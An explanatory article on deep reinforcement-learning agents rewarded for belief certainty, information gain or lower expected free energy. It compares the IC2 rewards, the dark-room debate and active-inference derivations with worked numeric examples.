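# Deep reinforcement-learning agents rewarded for sharper beliefs or lower expected free energy

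## What does it mean to reward an agent for sharper beliefs?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, a number it receives after each action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and in deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network with many layers. Experience usually comes in episodes, each with a fresh start and an end point, such as one game or one attempt at a maze. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards over an episode, often with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes this standard formulation.

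A person usually specifies an agent's reward, such as points in a game or distance to a target. This is called an extrinsic reward, and Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, note that deep agents mostly fail when such rewards are sparse. The agent computes an intrinsic reward itself, from its own record of what it has seen and done. Designers often add the two together, $r = \alpha r_{int} + \beta r_{ext}$, and may set either weight to zero. Under the survey's definition, an intrinsic reward must also not depend on what the observations mean, which excludes hunger even though it arises inside the body. A reward for being certain qualifies because its formula is the same whatever the agent is unsure about.

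Two families of deep agents get their reward from their beliefs. Agents in the first earn reward for becoming certain about the hidden state of their world, which is its true state and only partly visible to them. Agents in the second lower their expected free energy, a score for future actions that combines preferred outcomes with information gain.

### Beliefs, and one sensor reading

An agent with a camera sees only what is in front of the camera. In Murphy's example, an image of a door could come from many different places in a building, each calling for a different action. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A policy that reacts only to the current image does worse here than one that uses the whole history. The agent can summarize that history as a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible hidden states given everything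 it has seen and done so far. It uses Bayes' rule to update the belief after each new observation.

Computing exact beliefs is infeasible in all but tiny problems. Deep agents therefore learn a world model, a network that infers a latent state (a learned variable standing in for the hidden state) and predicts how actions change it. The agent's belief is about this latent state, so the belief will be poor if the latent state represents the hidden state poorly. An agent can also do without beliefs and use a policy network with memory to process the history. Such policies often work well, but Murphy points out that they typically do not plan actions to gather information, because they do not explicitly represent uncertainty.

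Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. For a belief $q$ over latent states $z$,

$$H(q) = -\sum_z q(z)\log_2 q(z),$$

in bits. It is zero when all the probability sits on one value and largest when every value is equally likely. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution $q$ lies from another, $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_z q(z)\log_2\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}.$$

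It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping $q$ and $p$ generally changes the answer.

Suppose an object is in the left room or the right room, with equal probability. The belief is (0.5, 0.5) and its entropy is 1 bit. A sensor that is right 90% of the time now reports "left". By Bayes' rule the probability of "left" becomes

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9 + 0.5\times 0.1} = 0.9,$$

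and the entropy of (0.9, 0.1) is about 0.47 bits. The KL divergence from the old belief to the new one is about 0.53 bits, exactly the entropy that the reading removed.

The two quantities do not always match like this. If a second, independent reading also reports "left", the belief sharpens to about (0.988, 0.012) and the entropy drops below 0.1 bits. If the second reading reports "right", the belief returns to (0.5, 0.5). The agent is then less certain than before, but the KL divergence for that step is 0.74 bits because the belief changed a lot. So a reward for changing one's belief can be high when a reward for having a sharp belief is low. Neither reward depends on whether the belief is correct. After a single reading the agent is 90% confident, but one time in ten the object is in the other room.

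An ordinary POMDP agent values information only for the reward it eventually leads to. In a variant from planning research, the ρ-POMDP, the reward $\rho$ is a function of the belief itself. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (Thomas, Hutin and Buffet, 2021) uses it for problems where the whole task is to gather information. Negative belief entropy is a natural choice of $\rho$, and *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions For Scaling Up Active Perception* (2020) uses it as the example of a reward to approximate. In these problems the agent only has to perceive, not change anything.

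### Looking, stopping and hiding

If the object can move, switching rooms with probability 10% at every step, a belief of (0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.82, 0.18) after one unobserved step, and its entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.68 bits. Without new observations to sharpen the belief again, the entropy eventually returns to 1 bit.

An agent rewarded for certainty can stay near a moving object and keep taking readings, which don't affect how the object moves. Each reading roughly offsets the uncertainty added by the latest movement, so the agent's belief stays fairly sharp for as long as it keeps watching.

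The agent can also stop the object, if it has the means. The belief then no longer spreads between readings, so successive readings add up and the entropy falls towards zero. The agent can walk away and remain certain. This is the only available response that counts as control, in the sense that the agent's action changes the object's future.

An agent rewarded for accurate predictions can also score well by going where nothing moves. If it faces a blank wall in an empty, unlit room, it can predict its next observation almost perfectly. This is called the "dark room" problem. The agent gets a high score without learning or changing anything, and an experimenter who watched only the score could easily mistake this for success.

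Whether hiding earns an agent more reward depends on what the agent has to be certain about. In the two-room example, leaving does not help an agent whose belief covers the object's position, because that part of the belief drifts back to 1 bit of uncertainty while the agent sits in the dark. Hiding does help if the reward counts only what reaches the sensors, or if the world model never came to include the object, which leaves nothing to be uncertain about. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) make both points in *Information is Power*, the paper behind the IC2 agent, and they train a separate exploring policy so that the model's training data includes moving objects.

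Rhinehart and colleagues give the example of an agent in a field with trees, changeable weather and a wandering goat. An agent that minimises the entropy of its next observation moves to the corner where the least happens. An agent that minimises the entropy of its current belief finds the goat, but has no reason to stop it from moving predictably, such as by walking the same circle every day. To give the agent a reason to build a fence, Rhinehart and colleagues use the average of its beliefs over a whole episode, called the latent visitation. If the goat walks in a circle, this average is spread around the whole circle even though the belief at each moment is sharp. The average is narrow only if the goat stays in one place.

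### Intrinsic control and active inference

Intrinsic control is machine-learning research on agents that gain influence over their surroundings without being given a task. An early and still common measure is empowerment, which *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes as how much causal influence an agent has on the world it can perceive. Formally, it is a channel capacity, the most information that the agent's actions could carry to its own later sensor readings. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) interprets empowerment as a count of the distinguishable end states an agent could reach, so that 6 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm) means $e^6$, or about 400, states. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) did almost the opposite and rewarded agents for keeping to familiar states. They argued that in an unstable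 environment, where disruptions happen whatever the agent does, an agent seeking novelty can find it without acting, while an agent minimising surprise has to do something, such as build a shelter against the weather. Empowerment favours having many states within reach, while SMiRL favours visiting few of them. Both can be called control, so any claim that an agent has control should first define the word. SMiRL's formulation also assumes that the agent sees the full state. Rhinehart and colleagues extended the idea to agents with partial views, partly inspired by Maxwell's demon, the imaginary doorkeeper who sorts gas molecules by watching them and so gains the ability to do work. They describe their treatment of the physics as informal.

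Active inference came from neuroscience, chiefly from Karl Friston's group at University College London. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, start from the premise that a living thing must keep to a limited range of states, as a fish must keep to water, and so must avoid surprise. Surprise here is a technical quantity, $-\log P(o)$, the negative log probability of an observation $o$. A brain cannot compute it directly, because that would mean summing over every possible cause of the observation. It can compute an upper bound, the variational free energy, which Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, write as

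$$F = \mathrm{KL}\big(Q(s)\,\|\,P(s\mid o)\big) - \log P(o),$$

where $Q(s)$ is the agent's belief about the hidden state $s$. Perception lowers $F$ by moving the belief towards the correct posterior, the one Bayes' rule would give. Action lowers it by changing what the senses receive. On this account there is no separate reward signal: Sajid and colleagues treat reward as one more observation, which the agent may have a prior preference for. To choose among future actions the agent needs a forward-looking version of the score, and that is the expected free energy.

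The two lines of work have never been entirely separate. Berseth and colleagues name the free-energy principle as an inspiration. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, proved that for some problems minimising expected free energy is the same as solving a ρ-POMDP that rewards expected information gain, with the weight on information fixed at 1 instead of tuned by hand, as it normally is. Their proof covers problems in which the agent observes and then commits to a decision. It also covers problems in which the agent alternates between observing and acting, provided that gathering information doesn't change the hidden state. This condition excludes stopping the object in order to know where it is, because doing so changes the hidden state.

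### The dark-room dispute

The dark room began as an objection to Friston's theory that organisms minimise surprise, which seems to imply that they should shut their eyes and stay in bed. Friston and colleagues reported in 2009 that their friends and colleagues invariably raised this objection. They answered that an organism cannot stay there for long without being surprised by dehydration or low blood sugar. They added that lowering the entropy of an agent's sensations lowers the entropy of the hidden states behind them only if the agent also keeps its senses informative. They assumed that natural selection had ensured this, but a simulated robot's camera did not evolve. Rhinehart and colleagues also criticise this step, because the proof linking sensory entropy to hidden-state entropy requires a smooth one-to-one match between states and observations, which fails as soon as anything is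 out of view.

The fullest exchange is a three-way conversation by Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Thornton, the information theorist, argues that if surprise means the improbability of raw sensory data, agents should head for the nearest dark room. But if surprise is relative to whatever interpretation the agent has, almost any behaviour reduces surprise under some interpretation, and the free-energy principle looks true by definition. Friston accepts that surprise is relative to a model but denies that this makes the theory empty. He replies that a creature whose model predicts a stimulating world will find a dark room surprising and leave it, while cave-dwelling animals, which have a different model, will stay.

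Thornton replies by imagining four camera robots at a football match. All four minimise surprise but assign probabilities in different ways, and all detect a blob of pink pixels. One robot's model predicts that images consist of blobs, so it does nothing. Another's model includes football, so it infers that a pink elephant is on the pitch and flees. Friston replies that selection, or a designer, would keep the robot with the lowest average surprise. That may be fair for evolved creatures, but for an engineered agent the example seems more like a warning, because the agent's behaviour will depend heavily on what its world model happened to learn.

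In 2020 Sun and Firestone reopened the argument in *The Dark Room Problem*. They argue that hunger does not solve the problem, because growing hunger is easy to predict. They also argue that if people leave dark rooms because they predict they will not stay, the same kind of explanation would cover any behaviour. Seth, Millidge and colleagues replied in *Curious Inferences* that an agent minimising free energy over a long horizon has to minimise expected free energy, which contains an information-gain term. They say this term draws the agent out of the room, even if leaving increases prediction error in the short run. They add that such models make testable predictions.

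An information-seeking term gives an artificial agent a reason to find the moving object rather than hide. It does not yet settle whether the agent would control the object, because a freely moving object is a steady source of information and the agent may have good reason to leave it moving.

Thornton expected computer simulation to settle the matter, and deep agents are one way of running the test. Researchers first need to find out whether the agents stop the moving parts of their world or only watch or avoid them. That requires measuring the hidden state, because an agent's own score can look good in all of those cases. They also need to check whether a confident agent is right. If an agent has an information-seeking term, they should compare it with the same agent without the term and with an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent on the same task. A result from one team's code is more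 convincing if another team can rebuild the agent and reproduce the result, or remove the agent's parts one at a time and find that the part named in the paper's title produced the result.

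## Which quantities are rewarded, and what behaviour does each favour?

Much of an agent's best behaviour can be worked out from its reward formula without training a network. Rhinehart and colleagues define four rewards that combine the same beliefs in different ways. Even with one moving object and three possible responses to it, the four rewards favour different behaviour. In the same comparison, expected free energy without preferences favours the same behaviour as one of the four, and only a fairly strong preference changes that.

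### Four rewards from the same beliefs

At each step $t$ the world model supplies a belief $q_t(z)$ over the latent state $z$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the latent visitation is

$$\bar q(z)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}q_t(z).$$

The certainty reward is minus the belief entropy,

$$r^{\text{cert}}_t=-H(q_t)=\mathbb{E}_{q_t}[\log q_t(z)].$$

Its highest possible value is zero.

State information gain compares the new belief with what the world model predicted one step earlier:

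$$r^{\text{info}}_t=\mathbb{E}_{q_{t-1}(z_{t-1})}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_t(z_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big).$$

Here $p$ is the model's prediction of the next latent state from the previous one and the agent's action $a_{t-1}$. The agent earns nothing from an object that moves exactly as predicted. Rhinehart and colleagues add that an agent may earn this reward by setting off chaotic events that it only partly understands, and end up less certain than if it had stood still.

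The niche creation reward is the expected log of the latent visitation under the current belief,

$$r^{\text{niche}}_t=\mathbb{E}_{q_t}[\log \bar q(z)].$$

A niche here is a set of conditions in which the agent can reliably remain. The agent receives a high reward when its current belief falls on latent states that have been common during the episode. One can read this as SMiRL's reward for familiar states, applied to beliefs.

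The IC2 reward is minus the KL divergence from the current belief to the latent visitation,

$$r^{\text{IC2}}_t=-\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,\bar q)=\mathbb{E}_{q_t}[\log\bar q(z)-\log q_t(z)].$$

The IC2 reward depends on how closely the current belief matches the average belief, and a vague belief can match a vague average perfectly. Comparing the formulas gives $r^{\text{niche}}=r^{\text{cert}}+r^{\text{IC2}}$. Since $r^{\text{cert}}$ is the negative entropy of the current belief, the IC2 reward equals the niche-creation reward plus that entropy.

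Rhinehart and colleagues also trained agents on the sum of niche creation and state information gain. The separate exploring policy has its own reward, which approximates model information gain. They keep seven versions of the network that predicts the next latent state, with parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_7$, and reward the explorer for reaching situations where the seven disagree:

$$r^{\text{explore}}_t=\mathrm{Var}_i\big[\log p_{\theta_i}(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big],\qquad z_t\sim q_t.$$

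The explorer's experience goes only into training the world model. The policy that earns the other rewards learns from its own experience.

### Splitting the visitation entropy

Rhinehart and colleagues state their aim as minimising the entropy of the latent visitation. That entropy splits into two parts. Replacing the $\bar q$ outside the logarithm with its definition, and then adding and subtracting $\log q_t$, gives

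$$H(\bar q)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_z q_t(z)\log\bar q(z)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(q_t)+\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,\bar q).$$

The average belief entropy measures how unsure the agent is at a typical moment, and the average divergence measures how much its beliefs change during the episode. Nearly all of $H(\bar q)$ comes from the divergence when the agent watches a goat walk in circles, and from the belief entropy when it never finds the goat.

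The middle expression is the average niche creation reward with its sign reversed, so maximising niche creation over an episode is the same as minimising the visitation entropy. The IC2 reward keeps only the divergence. Niche creation therefore matches the paper's stated aim, while the reward the agent is named after does not. The two rewards differ only by a term that measures the agent's uncertainty.

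Even for niche creation, the match is only approximate, for two reasons. First, the identity needs the average belief over the whole episode, which isn't available until the episode ends, so Rhinehart and colleagues use the average of the beliefs so far. Second, they define the visitation across many runs of the policy but estimate it within a single episode, which changes the behaviour that is rewarded. An agent that stops an object wherever it finds it has a narrow visitation in every episode. But if the object ends up somewhere different each time, the average across episodes is wide, and to narrow it the agent would have to put the object in the same place every time. Rhinehart and colleagues mention averaging over several episodes as a possible extension that would need more computation.

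### An object that jumps among four cells

Suppose an object occupies one of four cells and at every step jumps to a cell picked at random, each with probability 1/4. The agent can look away. It can watch, which shows it the object's cell exactly. Or it can stop the object and remember where it is. Assume that the agent's world model is correct. In the long run the rewards per step, in bits, are:

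| Reward | Look away | Watch | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| State information gain | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Niche creation | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| IC2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Niche creation + state information gain | −2 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that looks away always has the same belief, 1/4 on each cell, with an entropy of 2 bits, so its belief never differs from its average belief. An agent that watches has a sharp belief at every step, but the object keeps changing cells, so its average belief spreads over all four. Each sighting gives 2 bits of information because the model's best prediction was 1/4 for each cell. Once the agent has stopped the object, its belief is sharp and stays on one cell. It has nothing left to learn, so every entry is zero.

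Of these rewards, only niche creation makes stopping the object the single best choice. State information gain is highest if the agent leaves the object moving and watches it forever. The certainty reward and the sum in the last row are the same whether the agent watches the object or stops it.

The table also shows a limit to the IC2 paper's claim that minimising belief entropy is equivalent to maximising expected state information gain. Information gain is the entropy of the prediction minus the entropy left after looking, so the two are equivalent when the agent's actions do not affect how predictable the object is. Stopping the object makes it more predictable, so certainty stays at its maximum while information gain falls to zero.

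IC2 gives the same score to an agent that has stopped the object and to one that never looks and has no idea where it is. In a finite episode, looking away scores higher. Suppose the agent looks away for ten steps and stops the object on the eleventh. Its belief is now sharp while its running average is still mostly flat, so its IC2 reward drops to about −1.65 bits. The reward recovers to −0.68 at step 20 and −0.11 at step 100, but the agent would have received zero throughout if it had kept looking away. Under niche creation, the rewards after stopping are the same, but continuing to look away gives −2 bits per step, so stopping raises the reward immediately.

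Rhinehart and colleagues saw a similar delay when they plotted the rewards in a simulated room with a bouncing box. The niche creation and IC2 rewards both fell while the agent was moving in to trap the box against a wall, and rose once the box was trapped. They conclude that if the episode is long enough, the reward gained from the stable result outweighs the reward lost during the preparation.

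The entropy bonus in IC2 is deliberate. Rewarding broader beliefs should encourage the agent to explore, and it may then find a broader niche. The worry is presumably that an agent rewarded for certainty from the start will settle for the first quiet arrangement it finds. But the bonus equally rewards an agent whose belief is broad because it has not looked.

### Variational free energy and expected free energy

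One can also write variational free energy, the upper bound on the surprise of an observation $o$, using a generative model $p(o,z)$, the joint probability that the world model gives to latent states and observations:

$$F=\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}[\ln q(z)-\ln p(o,z)]=\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)-\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}[\ln p(o\mid z)].$$

The KL divergence, known as complexity, measures how far the belief has moved from the model's prior. The other term, accuracy, measures how well the believed latent states explain the observation. Machine-learning researchers call $-F$ the evidence lower bound, and Rhinehart and colleagues train IC2's world model by maximising it. Both families of agent can therefore use the same quantity for perception, but they choose actions differently.

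To choose actions, an active-inference agent scores plans before the observations exist. A plan $\pi$ is a fixed sequence of actions, which papers in this field usually call a policy. For one future step, the expected free energy is

$$G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{q(o,z\mid\pi)}[\ln q(z\mid\pi)-\ln\tilde p(o,z)].$$

Here $q(z\mid\pi)$ is the agent's prediction of the latent state if it follows the plan, and $\tilde p$ is a biased version of the generative model in which preferred outcomes are more probable. The agent sums $G$ over future steps and favours plans with a low total.

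Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, catalogue the ways of splitting this score. The most common one puts the preferences on observations, $\tilde p(o,z)=\tilde p(o)\,q(z\mid o)$, and gives

$$G=-\mathbb{E}[\ln\tilde p(o)]-\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid o)\,\|\,q(z\mid\pi)\big).$$

The first part is the preference term. If a designer sets $\tilde p(o)$ proportional to $e^{r(o)}$ for a reward $r$, this part is minus the expected reward, up to a constant. The second part, the information-seeking term, is the expected state information gain. It is subtracted, so a plan expected to yield more information gets a lower, and therefore better, score.

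The other common split puts the preferences on latent states, $\tilde p(o,z)=p(o\mid z)\,\tilde p(z)$:

$$G=\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\pi)\,\|\,\tilde p(z)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid\pi)}\,H[p(o\mid z)].$$

The KL divergence is known as risk and the expected entropy as ambiguity. Risk is low when the agent expects to end up in each latent state as often as the designer wants. Ambiguity is low when each latent state produces a definite observation.

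These two scores can differ. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) proved in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that the preference-plus-information form equals ambiguity plus risk over observations, $\mathrm{KL}(q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,\tilde p(o))$. Ambiguity plus risk over states is only an upper bound on that form. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) also warns against treating the two kinds of risk as automatically interchangeable.

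A designer cannot always convert a preference over observations into one over states. In an example from Champion and colleagues, a sensor reports the correct one of two states 60% of the time, and the designer wants the agent to see the reading for the first state 80% of the time. The required preference over states is 2 for the first state and −1 for the second, which are not valid probabilities. Even if the world were always in the first state, the sensor would report it only 60% of the time.

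If the agent is also unsure about the parameters $\theta$ of its world model, many versions of expected free energy subtract a further term,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta\mid o,z)\,\|\,q(\theta)\big),$$

which is the model information gain, also called novelty. Waldeck (2026), in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, shows how easily an approximation can remove it. A common shortcut treats beliefs about parameters as independent of beliefs about states and observations. Under that assumption no imagined observation can change the belief about $\theta$, so the term is zero for every plan. Approximations can also reverse the sign of an information-seeking term.

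### The jumping object under expected free energy

With the same four cells, an agent that uses this score and has flat preferences treats every observation, including a blank view, as equally welcome. The preference term is then the same for every plan, so only information gain affects the choice. Without this constant, looking away scores 0 bits, watching scores −2 and stopping scores 0. Lower is better, so the agent watches the object and never stops it, which is also the choice that state information gain favours.

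Now suppose that the object changes colour when it is stopped, and that the designer prefers this colour, so $\tilde p$ makes each observation of a stopped object $2^\beta$ times as probable as any other observation. Looking away still scores 0 and watching still scores −2, while keeping the object stopped and in view scores $-\beta$. The agent prefers to stop the object only if $\beta$ exceeds 2 bits, so the preferred observations must be more than four times as probable as the others. With $n$ cells the threshold is $\log_2 n$, so the designer needs a stronger preference for a stopped object when the object is harder to predict.

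The threshold makes the agent's behaviour depend on the scale of the reward. When preferences come from exponentiated rewards, 2 bits correspond to a reward difference of $\ln 4$, about 1.39 per step. This agent would keep watching the object if having it stopped were worth 1 point per step, but would stop it for 10 points. Because expected free energy fixes the weight of information at 1, multiplying every reward by ten changes what this agent should do, though it would not change what an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent should do.

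In this example, model information gain adds some value to watching only while the agent is still learning how the object moves. Once the agent knows that all four cells are equally likely, it learns nothing more about the model from further jumps, so this term is zero whatever the agent does. State information gain remains at 2 bits per sighting.

The result changes when the preferences are over latent states. If the agent prefers the four cells equally and the blank view counts as an observation that it predicts with certainty, looking away and watching both score 0, and stopping scores 2 bits. Watching no longer has an information advantage, and stopping is now the worst option. An equal preference over states means that the agent should expect to find the object equally often in each cell, which it cannot do once the object has stopped. Champion and colleagues describe the same effect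 in general terms, noting that the formula contains the entropy of the predicted states, which favours keeping many states within reach.

The result also depends on how the designer models looking away. If looking away produced one of four readings at random, ambiguity would add 2 bits to the score for looking away, and the agent would again favour watching. A noiseless blank wall has no ambiguity, so the ambiguity term alone gives an agent no reason to leave a dark room.

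### Does expected free energy follow from variational free energy?

Supporters of active inference have usually argued that consistency requires an agent to minimise expected free energy. An agent that minimises free energy must expect to go on minimising it, so it should choose plans that lead to low free energy. Since it does not know its future observations, it has to average the free energy over the possible ones. On this argument, curiosity follows from the theory, whereas other reinforcement-learning researchers have to add an exploration bonus.

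Millidge and colleagues deny that the average gives expected free energy. In their view a free energy of the future should keep the two properties that make the present one useful. It should measure the gap between the agent's belief after an observation and its generative model, and it should be an upper bound on surprise. The quantity that meets both conditions is

$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{q(o,z\mid\pi)}[\ln q(z\mid o)-\ln\tilde p(o,z)],$$

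which they call the free energy of the future. It differs from $G$ in one place. It contains the belief after the observation, $q(z\mid o)$, where $G$ contains the prediction before it, $q(z\mid\pi)$. The difference between those two logarithms, averaged, is the expected information gain, so

$$G(\pi)=\mathrm{FEF}(\pi)-\text{expected information gain}.$$

"Whence the Expected Free Energy?" splits the free energy of the future into accuracy and complexity. Information gain appears with a plus sign, which makes it a cost because agents minimise the total. The paper concludes that extending free energy into the future discourages exploration, and that expected free energy encourages it only because its definition subtracts the information gain.

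In the four-cell example, if the agent has no preferences and its beliefs are exact, the free energy of the future equals the entropy of the next observation, which is 0 bits for looking away, 2 for watching and 0 for stopping. The agent would therefore look away or stop rather than watch, and would have no reason to leave a dark room. If the designer puts preferences on observations, as in the first split of $G$, exact beliefs leave only $-\mathbb{E}[\ln\tilde p(o)]$, so the agent pursues preferred observations and is indifferent to information. Whether the free energy of the future discourages seeking information thus depends on how preferences enter the model, but neither version rewards it.

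Expected free energy also fails as an upper bound on expected surprise. When the agent's beliefs are accurate, expected free energy lies below expected surprise, so minimising it can widen the gap. Millidge and colleagues consider the defence that information gain fades as the agent learns, so the two quantities eventually agree. They accept this as a practical argument for exploring. The defence does not apply to the jumping object, because watching it yields 2 bits of information at every step for as long as it moves.

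Millidge and colleagues also examine earlier attempts at a derivation. Some of these assume that the agent's beliefs are the same before and after an observation, which makes the information gain they were meant to explain zero. Millidge and colleagues do not object to using expected free energy, and they limit their conclusion to models with discrete time steps. A connection might still exist in continuous time, where Friston first formulated the theory.

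### An alternative, and the later replies

Millidge and colleagues propose a different starting point: an agent should make what it predicts match what it wants. They define the free energy of the expected future as the divergence between the two,

$$\mathrm{FEEF}(\pi)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q(o,z\mid\pi)\,\|\,\tilde p(o,z)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid\pi)}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(o\mid z)\,\|\,\tilde p(o)\big)-\text{expected information gain}.$$

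The information-seeking term is the same as in expected free energy, but here it follows from a definition with an obvious meaning. Once an observation is known, the formula reduces to variational free energy, so one objective can serve both perception and planning.

The free energy of the expected future equals $G$ minus the ambiguity. The two scores agree in the four-cell example, where the sensor is noiseless and the ambiguity is zero, but they can differ when observations are noisy. For example, a screen might show one of four random pictures at each step, unrelated to any latent state. With flat preferences, expected free energy gives the agent no credit for looking at the screen, because the agent learns nothing about the latent state. The free energy of the expected future gives the agent 2 bits of credit, as much as for looking at the jumping object. Millidge and colleagues count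 the extra term as a further incentive to explore, but in a noisy world it could just as well distract the agent.

Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, noted that variational free energy treats past and future differently. Its accuracy term needs actual observations, so for future steps that term drops out and only beliefs about states remain. Their generalised free energy uses one objective for past and future by treating future observations as unknowns about which the agent has beliefs. Friston's school now mostly uses physics to justify expected free energy. According to *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), the form of expected free energy comes from a version of the free-energy principle that deals with whole paths through time. Millidge and colleagues had commented that an older physics argument, based on steady states, derives expected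 free energy from another free energy that itself needs justification.

Champion and colleagues looked for a single definition of expected free energy that would yield all its common forms. A definition based on risk over observations did so, with the state-based forms as upper bounds, but only for a restricted class of preferences, and nobody had yet justified that definition. A second definition has a known justification but yields only the state-based forms. In 2024, the form with an explicit information gain was therefore the one still without a justified derivation.

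The most direct reply, *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026), keeps variational free energy as the objective but adds "epistemic priors" to the generative model. These make a plan more probable in advance if it leads to more varied states, a state more probable if its observations are clearer, and an observation more probable if it teaches the agent more about the model's parameters. Minimising the variational free energy of this enlarged model is equivalent to minimising expected free energy plus a complexity penalty. The proof shows that ordinary inference can carry out the planning, but not why an agent should have these particular priors, which depend on its own beliefs. Waldeck makes the related point that expected free energy is not a variational free energy for any fixed model.

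Nuijten and colleagues also tested agents without the epistemic priors in a T-maze, a small maze with a reward in one of two arms and a cue elsewhere that shows which arm. Over 200 episodes, the agent with the priors always visited the cue and always found the reward. Two versions without them never visited the cue, and they found the reward in 48% and 52% of episodes. In these agents, the curiosity came from the added priors rather than from plain variational free energy, which agrees with Millidge and colleagues.

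In a second maze, with random transitions, standard expected-free-energy planning visited the cue in only 66% of episodes. It scores fixed sequences of actions, so it cannot account for how the agent will act differently after seeing the cue. A version that lets later actions depend on the state reached visited the cue in every episode.

In a follow-up, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, rewrote the epistemic priors as entropy terms added to the variational free energy of the original model:

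$$\sum_t\big(2H(o_t\mid z_t,\theta)-H(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_t)-H(o_t\mid z_t)\big).$$

They found that even this is not enough for proper planning, because without one more term, $\sum_t H(a_t\mid z_{t-1})$, an agent can choose plans that work only if chance events turn out favourably. In their view, everything specific to active inference lies in the choice of such terms, a mathematical position close to that of Millidge and colleagues.

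If the free-energy principle does not single out one objective, a designer can try others. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) had already described expected free energy alongside other intrinsic rewards that could replace it in an agent. Millidge and colleagues cite its suggestion that empowerment might be one such reward.

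## How does an agent form a belief about hidden state from images?

The comparison of rewards in the four-cell example assumed that the agent's world model was correct. An agent with a camera starts without such a model. It has to learn from grids of pixel values both what the hidden state consists of and how uncertain to be about it. Many agents in both families do this with a latent state-space model, a world model that tracks a latent state from step to step.

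### Predict, correct, reconstruct

The model consists of three neural networks. The prior predicts the next latent state from the previous one and the agent's action, before the new image arrives. The posterior uses the image to correct that prediction, and the corrected distribution is the agent's belief $q_t(z_t)$. The decoder generates an image from a latent state. The cycle of prediction and correction is the same as in the two-room example, except that the networks have to learn both steps.

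They learn from recorded sequences of images and actions. Training maximises

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{q_t(z_t)}[\log p(o_t\mid z_t)]-\mathbb{E}_{q_{t-1}(z_{t-1})}\mathrm{KL}\big(q_t(z_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big)\Big),$$

which is the evidence lower bound, or minus the variational free energy, summed over time. The reconstruction term is high when the decoder can redraw the image from the latent state, so it pushes the model to store what the image contains. The KL divergence is low when the prior's prediction was close to the corrected belief. It teaches the prior to anticipate what comes next, and it makes the posterior pay for any detail that the prior could not have predicted. With reconstruction alone, the model could copy each image into the latent state and learn nothing about motion. With the KL divergence alone, it could map every image to the same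 latent state, which is perfectly predictable and useless.

This KL divergence is also the state-information-gain reward. Training lowers it on the recorded data, while an agent with that reward looks for places where it stays high.

Because the two terms trade off, the model that scores best may leave an object out. Suppose a white four-pixel object jumps at random among 25 places on a black background, in greyscale images with brightness between 0 and 1. Storing its position takes $\ln 25$, or about 3.2 nats, per step. If the decoder treats pixel errors as Gaussian with variance 1, knowing the position improves the reconstruction term by only about 1.9 nats. The model therefore scores higher if it ignores the object and draws a faint blur. Small, unpredictable objects are the easiest to lose in this way, even though an agent ought to be uncertain about them.

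### The world model in IC2

Rhinehart and colleagues use a latent state made of 16 categorical variables, each with 16 possible values. The state therefore has $16^{16}$ possible combinations and a maximum entropy of 64 bits.

The prior is recurrent. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that updates its memory at every step, takes in the latest latent state and the action. Another layer uses this memory to compute 256 logits (unnormalised log probabilities), one for each value of each variable. The softmax function turns each group of 16 logits into probabilities that sum to 1.

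To form the posterior, a convolutional network compresses the image into 1,024 numbers, and a further layer turns these and the action into another 256 logits. The model adds these logits to the prior's and applies the softmax again. Adding log probabilities multiplies probabilities, so this step has the form of Bayes' rule. In the two-room example, a belief of (0.82, 0.18) has log odds of about 1.52 in favour of "left". A reading of "left" from a sensor that is right 90% of the time adds $\ln 9$, or about 2.20. The total is 3.71, which gives a probability of 0.976, the same as Bayes' rule. When an image holds no evidence about a variable, the image network should output equal logits for all of its values, which leaves the prediction unchanged. The architecture therefore allows the agent to keep its belief about a goat after the goat leaves view, though the network still has to learn to do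 this.

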